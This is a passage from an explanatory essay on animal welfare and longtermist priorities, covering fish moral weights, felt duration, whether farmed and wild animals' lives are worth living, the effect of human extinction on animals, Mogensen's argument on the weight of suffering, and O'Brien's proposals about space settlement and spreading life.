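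The team also recorded each trait as present or absent, though many come in degrees, and it found few negative results. Fischer accepts that these problems could justify lowering the estimates by perhaps 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. A cut of 25% to 50% would make little difference to the comparison with wild animals. If the average wild fish had a salmon's median of 0.056, then 10^13 fish would count for 70 times as much as humanity, and 10^15 for 7,000 times as much. The project didn't study tiny deep-water fish, which may differ from salmon in this respect.

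### Do some animals live through more time?

Some animals may experience more in each second than people do. Since pain is worse the longer it lasts, a minute of pain might then be worse for them. Most of the evidence concerns vision. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. It is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities used this kind of evidence, along with neurology and behaviour, to suggest that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

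In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen doubts that an animal's pain is worse because it feels longer. GPI circulated the paper in 2023, and *Noûs* published it in 2025. He first distinguishes felt duration from beliefs about duration. Someone in pain for six minutes who believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If felt duration matters, something about the experience itself must make it feel longer, and Mogensen considers two theories of what that is.

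One theory is that an experience feels longer when thought is faster. People in car accidents often say that time slowed down, perhaps because they were thinking unusually fast relative to the events around them. Mogensen accepts this as a plausible account of the feeling, but he doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because one's other thoughts are moving faster. Fast thinking may make a person dwell on the pain and so make it more intense, but then the added intensity is what makes the pain worse. The theory is also hard to apply to other species, because there may be no common unit for comparing amounts of bee thought and human thought.

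The other theory fits the flicker evidence better. Some experiments suggest that conscious experience is a series of separate frames, like a film. An animal with more frames per second would notice faster flickering and might live through more subjective time. Mogensen objects to inferring that twice as many frames of pain means twice as much pain, because a mind could, in principle, have continuous experience with no frames. Counting its whole uninterrupted experience as a single frame would imply that eight hours of pain is no worse for it than one second. Frames therefore can't be the basic unit of how bad pain is, and anyone who thinks that more frames make pain worse has to explain why.

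One of the two explanations Mogensen tries is that a mind with more frames per second might pick up short peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out. Suppose that the badness of pain is the square of its intensity. Two moments at intensities 2 and 8 then have a total badness of 4 + 64 = 68, while two moments blurred to their average of 5 have only 25 + 25 = 50. But this explanation doesn't apply to a steady pain, which has no peaks.

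Alternatively, there might be gaps of unconsciousness between frames. If each frame lasts a fixed time, more frames would fill more of each minute with pain, but only until the gaps closed. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing all the gaps multiplies the time in pain by 1 + y/x, so with equal frames and gaps it at most doubles. On this account, more frames make things worse by increasing the clock time in pain, so felt duration still isn't what matters.

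Many people believe in felt duration because of a different thought experiment. Imagine that a computer replays every experience of a woman called Simone, once over several decades and once in under an hour. If both runs feel the same to her, they seem equally good for her. Mogensen replies by describing a mind that has almost no memory and feels one constant pain, for either one second or two. Each moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one, and the mind could never tell which it was having, yet the longer pain seems worse. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that indistinguishable experiences must be equally bad, but it doesn't show that the slow replay of Simone's life contains more welfare than the fast one, which many people will still find hard to believe. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge to find a better theory and says he can't prove that none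 exists.

If Mogensen is right, Rethink Priorities should drop its adjustment for subjective time, which uses flicker-fusion rates but discounts them for uncertainty. Even without that discount, the animals with the fastest vision have rates only about six times the human rate. That difference is small compared with the disagreement over a chicken's moral weight, where the highest estimate is about 100,000 times the lowest.

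### Are animals' lives worth living?

A wide welfare range makes both good and bad lives count for more, so it doesn't settle whether an additional animal is a benefit or a cost. Kuruc and McFadden had to take a position on this when they put animals into a climate-economy model. A totalist welfare function that includes animals has this general form, added up over all years:

total welfare = (number of people × average human welfare) + (number of animals × moral weight × average animal welfare)

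The second bracket differs for each species. As in the rich meat eater problem, additional animals are a benefit of producing meat if average animal welfare is positive and a harm if it is negative. Philosophers call the argument that they are a benefit "the logic of the larder." Kuruc and McFadden also used a critical-level version, in which an additional life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above a set level. If that level is above zero, even a mildly pleasant life can count as a loss.

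Dusel and Wieck point out that Kuruc and McFadden used no indicators of animal welfare, such as lameness or space per animal. Kuruc and McFadden instead assumed that farmed animals have negative welfare and combined this assumption with standard slaughter ages and carcass weights. They used the poverty line of $1.90 a day as a reference point to express the results in money.

Slaughter age and carcass weight matter because they determine how many days of animal life go into each kilogram of meat. Suppose a chicken lives for 42 days and yields 2 kilograms of meat, while a steer lives for 540 days and yields 300. A kilogram of chicken then takes 21 days of life, and a kilogram of beef takes less than two. If a day is equally bad for both animals and they have the same moral weight, chicken causes more than ten times as much harm per kilogram as beef. Slaughter records can supply the number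 of days, but they don't show whether those days are worse than not living at all, which determines whether the result is a welfare loss or a gain. Espinosa and Treich, the French economists who argued for a meat levy, instead had experts assess how far each farming system deprives animals of basic freedoms, and allowed for positive as well as negative welfare.

There is strong evidence that many farmed animals suffer badly. In *Longtermism and animals*, Browning and Veit describe broiler chickens that live in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each and often go lame because breeders have selected them for rapid growth. Breeding sows often live in stalls too small to turn around in, with nothing to build a nest from. Browning and Veit conclude that most farmed animals probably have more suffering than pleasure in their lives. That seems likely for these chickens and sows, but much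 less certain for animals such as beef cattle that spend most of their lives on pasture.

Global Priorities Institute philosophers were more cautious in 2024, when they complained that such claims often rest on intuition. One of their reasons is that common methods of assessing animal welfare may only rank conditions. An inspector can establish that a hen is better off in a barn than in a cage without knowing whether either life is worth living. The problem exists for humans too. Some surveys ask people to place their lives on a scale, and researchers sometimes treat the midpoint as the zero level. Most people put themselves below it, but there is reason to think that people consider lives well below the midpoint worth living. It is not surprising that nobody has found the zero level for cod, since it is hard to find even for people, who can answer questions.

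The usual argument that suffering outweighs pleasure in nature starts from reproduction. If a pair of fish has a thousand young and the population stays the same size, about 998 of them die before they can replace their parents. Ng, Tomasik and others infer that most wild animals' lives are short and consist mainly of dying. But this argument assumes that the young are already sentient when they die, and that a painful death outweighs whatever came before it. A fish that dies as an egg presumably doesn't suffer. Browning and Veit agree that suffering in the wild is widespread but doubt that it outweighs positive experience. Reason reports that MacAskill was also unsure whether it does, although he judged the welfare of farmed land animals to be clearly negative.

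## What changes in long-term priorities if animals count?

O'Brien put a number on one long-term project for animals, which is keeping wildlife off one other planet. He assumed that 10^13 wild animals die on Earth each year and that each has one minute of net suffering, or one more minute of suffering than of happiness. The other planet would have as much suffering as Earth and would support animals for a billion years. If people could make this outcome 0.1 percentage points less likely, the expected benefit would be:

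10^13 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 19 million years of suffering for each year on the planet

19 million × 1 billion × 0.001 ≈ 19 trillion years of suffering prevented

O'Brien's yearly figure of 18.2 million is slightly too low. He estimates that animals used for food experience 16 billion years of suffering every year, so the project would do as much good as ending all of that suffering for about 1,190 years.

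The figure of 1,190 years is based on the assumption that wild animals' lives are bad on balance. Suppose someone gives that a probability of c, and thinks that if the lives are good, they are as good as O'Brien thinks they are bad. Keeping wildlife off the planet then prevents a harm with probability c and a benefit of the same size with probability 1 − c, so she should multiply the figure by 2c − 1. At c = 0.9, it falls to about 950 years, at 0.6 to about 240, and at 0.5 to zero. Below 0.5, keeping wildlife off the planet does more harm than good in expectation.

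On the same figures, farmed animals now suffer about 840 times as much each year as wild ones. The wild total is larger only because wild suffering continues for a billion years, and farming on today's scale would match it in about 1.2 million years. With O'Brien's higher estimate of 10^15 wild deaths a year, farmed animals still suffer about eight times as much each year. So if settlers might bring animal farming with them and continue it for a very long time, preventing that could matter as much as keeping wildlife off the planet.

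O'Brien gives no cost for the project and doesn't show that any action would achieve the 0.1%. He says both need empirical research. The missing probability matters a great deal, because over a billion years even a tiny change in the risk looks valuable. A campaign that cut farmed animals' suffering by 1% for ten years would prevent 1.6 billion years of it. An effort to keep wildlife off the planet would match that if it lowered the risk by only one in 12 million. Nobody knows whether a treaty on space contamination would lower the risk by one in a thousand, one in 12 million or not at all.

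### Is preventing human extinction good for animals?

Most longtermists give high priority to preventing human extinction, and many events that could kill every human would leave other animals alive. The GPI working paper *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which would probably not spread to distantly related species.

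Farming would end if humans died out. The forum post *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* suggests that predators would kill most domestic animals, while dogs and horses might become more like their wild ancestors. The effect on wild animals is much less clear. O'Brien thinks their numbers could grow with more land available. But the post cites a very cautious estimate by Tomasik that humans have reduced wild animal numbers by only about 5% or 10%, and fishing may even have increased fish numbers. Another species might also eventually develop technology and farm animals.

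Some people conclude that human extinction might be good. In *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, carried by Gulf News, the philosopher Todd May blames humans for harming animals through climate change, habitat destruction and factory farming. Someone who thinks that wild animals have bad lives wouldn't count all of these against humanity, because destroying a forest counts in humanity's favour if it means that fewer animals are born into such lives.

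O'Brien argues that humans may be the only species that could ever reduce wild animal suffering. But humans might also spread it. Suppose human survival brings a 10% chance that people end wild animal suffering on Earth, and a 1% chance that they take equally miserable wildlife to other planets. If they would take it to more than ten planets, survival is worse for wild animals than human extinction, and that leaves out farmed animals. This may be too pessimistic, since people who could reform Earth's ecosystems could presumably reform others too.

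Rowe's conclusion in *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* (2020) depends less on such guesses. Even after leaving out nearly all invertebrates and heavily discounting the remaining animals, Rowe found that it would take about 1.6 trillion people for human welfare to matter as much in total as animal welfare. For a totalist who thinks animals have good lives, preventing the extinction of humans alone would then be almost negligible compared with preventing animal extinction. If animals have bad lives, human survival is valuable mainly because humans could look after them. Another forum post, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, adds that if the world is bad on balance and will stay that way, an event that destroyed all life could be an improvement, whereas one that killed only humans would not.

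O'Brien criticised Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, for suggesting that humanity could save animal species by moving them to other planets. Ord replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was describing what humanity could do, not claiming that it should. He thinks animals matter a great deal, but he focuses on humans mainly because they are "the only moral agents we know of", so if they die out, nobody will be trying to make the future good or just for anyone. He doubts that the living world is bad on balance, and wants people to protect humanity's potential first and then think very carefully about how to use it.

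Ord's argument works well for someone who can't decide whether wild lives are good or bad. At c = 0.5, O'Brien's project has no expected value, but it is still useful to have people around who might find out the answer and act on it. This assumes that they would want to know, and a society that had locked in indifference to animals would still be full of moral agents who might not. Ord agrees that preventing such a lock-in could be very important.

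Even people who agree on all these facts can disagree about extinction, because they hold different population axiologies. Totalism leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of people with excellent lives. One can avoid this by setting a critical level for new lives well above zero. But Mogensen points out that most animals would probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. The world would then be better with hardly any animals, and the decline of wildlife would no longer count against humanity. A lower level for animals avoids this, but it implies that enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than a flourishing human population.

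### Can happiness outweigh the worst suffering?

All the sums so far assume that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, presents an argument that this is false. He concludes that there could be a life so terrible that adding it to the world would make things worse, no matter how many happy lives came with it. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, but wants to know what people must give up to avoid it. His premises are roughly these:

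- Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- People whose existence and welfare are the same either way don't affect which of two populations is better.
- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many happy lives one adds, adding enough bad lives with them makes things worse overall, even if each of those lives is only just not worth living.

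The fourth premise implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Otherwise, one tortured life would be no worse than some number of barely bad lives, say a million. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion times a million barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise. By the fifth premise, enough barely bad lives would outweigh the happiness of a huge number of added happy people. A single tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives together, so it outweighs the happiness too.

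People sometimes support this conclusion with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens leave when they learn this. Since leaving doesn't help the child, Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with these citizens because it is wrong to use her in this way. That doesn't imply that the city's happiness is too small to outweigh her suffering.

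Somebody will almost certainly have a terrible life in the future, so the conclusion seems to imply that it would be better if all sentient life ended now. Mogensen replies that the threshold might be so low that nobody will ever have such a life, and that a theory about which outcomes are better doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. If animals count, killing only the humans wouldn't be enough to prevent such lives, since an animal's life might also fall below the threshold. A sow who spends years in a narrow stall is a more likely example than a fish that dies minutes after hatching, because the threshold applies to the welfare of a whole life.

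Rejecting the first premise doesn't help much, because one can still show that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Even if that number is ten billion, it is tiny compared with the 10^28 future people some researchers expect.

Another way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the fourth premise and accept, as totalists already do, that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. This view allows happiness to outweigh torture, but it also means that trillions of small, brief animal lives could outweigh everything good in human lives.

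Mogensen is most interested in rejecting the fifth premise. Perhaps some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh them. One theory of this kind gives each life two scores, the first for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and the second for more trivial pleasures and pains. The second score matters only when the first scores are tied. One excellent life at (1, 0) and a trillion barely bad lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1 trillion), which is still better than an empty world at (0, 0).

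This could determine whether the world is good on balance. The many young fish that die soon after hatching may have bad lives, but Mogensen suggests that these are only barely bad, because they are very short and the fish may be barely conscious. About 28% of the broiler chickens in one study had some pain from leg problems shortly before slaughter, but the agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk judged that American broilers on average have lives worth living. Mogensen expects that if they are wrong, the average broiler's life is only slightly bad. On the two-score theory, the best human lives could then outweigh any number of such chicken and fish lives.

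The theory is much less reassuring about animals with worse lives. Norwood and Lusk thought that caged hens, veal calves and most pigs have bad lives. They thought the same of broilers' parents, which get only 25% to 35% of the food they would like to eat. If prolonged misery can make the first score negative, enough of these animals could outweigh the best human lives.

### Would the best future contain people?

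Totalism can also make human survival less important by favouring other happy animals. In *Longtermism and animals*, Browning and Veit imagine that dogs can feel as much pleasure as humans but are much easier to satisfy. That would be a reason to want more dogs, perhaps even if that meant having fewer people.

In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) develops this idea by asking how much welfare each species produces from a given amount of resources. If only welfare has value, a unit of it counts equally in any species, and resources are limited, then totalists should want as many members of the most efficient species as possible. O'Brien uses mice as his example, though he thinks another species is probably more efficient.

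A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so the food for one person could feed 600 mice. Even if a person enjoyed a meal 100 times as much as a mouse does, the mice together would get six times as much pleasure from the same food. Rethink Priorities hadn't estimated a welfare range for mice, so O'Brien assumed a quarter of the human range, based on the organization's estimates for other animals. The food would then produce up to 150 times as much welfare at any moment if it went to mice.

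The same food produces more welfare when it feeds mice instead of people, as long as each mouse has more than a 600th of a person's welfare. A mouse has only about a 1,200th as many neurons as a human, so if welfare is proportional to neuron count, the mice get only half as much welfare from the food as people would. O'Brien's example therefore depends on how the disagreement about moral weight is resolved. It also leaves out the work of feeding and housing the mice, which they can't do for themselves, though he allows for a small human population to look after them, or machines that might eventually replace it.

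Totalists have ways to make the Repugnant Conclusion less troubling in practice. Michael Huemer argues that making the human population as large as possible would probably reduce total welfare, so totalists should aim for a smaller population with better lives. Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that the vast populations in the thought experiment are imaginary. To create them, governments would also have to control people's reproduction, which would be monstrous. O'Brien replies that these answers don't work for mice. People already farm hundreds of billions of crustaceans, fish and chickens a year, it is fairly easy to control how small animals breed, and food for one mouse costs only about £7 a year. He admits that people won't agree to fill the world with mice, but says a committed totalist could still start a colony.

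O'Brien finds this future unappealing because it would have low average welfare, no art or philosophy, few other species and no wild animals. One could avoid it by holding that distinctively human activities produce far more welfare than simple pleasures. Mogensen's two-score theory would do this, although O'Brien notes that a very large finite difference is enough. But if humans are the most efficient species, totalists have a reason to replace wilderness with people, and the other animals still disappear. He therefore suggests that totalism may be too simple, and that a better theory might give value to things such as species diversity.

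A totalist who accepts the argument for mice still has a reason to prevent human extinction for now, but the reason is that nobody else would breed and care for the mice, rather than that the future should contain as many happy people as possible.

### O'Brien's six proposals

O'Brien ends his paper on longtermism with six proposals, which he calls tentative. They differ in how they relate to work on human survival:

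| Proposal | Relation to work on human survival |
|---|---|
| Support efforts to reduce existential risk to humanity | The same work, with an additional reason to do it |
| Invest in technology to help wild animals safely on a large scale | Depends on human survival, but competes for money |
| Promote anti-speciesism or concern for more kinds of beings | Makes human survival better for animals, but competes for money |
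| Teach people about wild animal suffering and the value of individual animals | Makes human survival better for wild animals, but competes for money |
| Decontaminate spacecraft strictly | Little conflict for robotic missions, but a possible conflict with settlement |
| Ban the spread of nonhuman life to other worlds | May prevent settlements that could help humanity survive |

The conflict over space could be serious. Mogensen describes Ord's view that humanity lacks several things it needs to survive its own technology in the long run, including settlements spread across space. Settlers would need food and might want living ecosystems. O'Brien himself says it is essentially impossible to remove the microbes that live in and on astronauts, so a strict ban on carrying nonhuman life would rule out human landings. Exempting people and their microbes, but not animals, would allow settlement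 and still prevent the quickest way of spreading animal suffering.

The proposals about values compete with work to prevent extinction mainly for money and people. A simple way to compare them is to multiply the probability that humanity survives by the value of the future if it does. O'Brien cites Ord's estimate of about a 17% risk of extinction this century, which leaves an 83% chance of survival. Raising that chance to 84% increases the expected value by about 1.2%, and so does making the future 1.2% better. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable, as long as the future is good on balance. If the future is bad, because of farms or miserable wildlife on many planets, a higher chance of survival makes things worse, but better values still help.

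Browning and Veit also favour changing values and building up knowledge while it is unclear what would help animals most. They add that if the present isn't an unusually influential time, it may be better to save money for later. But they also say some opportunities will be lost by waiting, such as in fish farming, a young industry growing worldwide, where the rules governments set now may affect how it treats animals for a long time.
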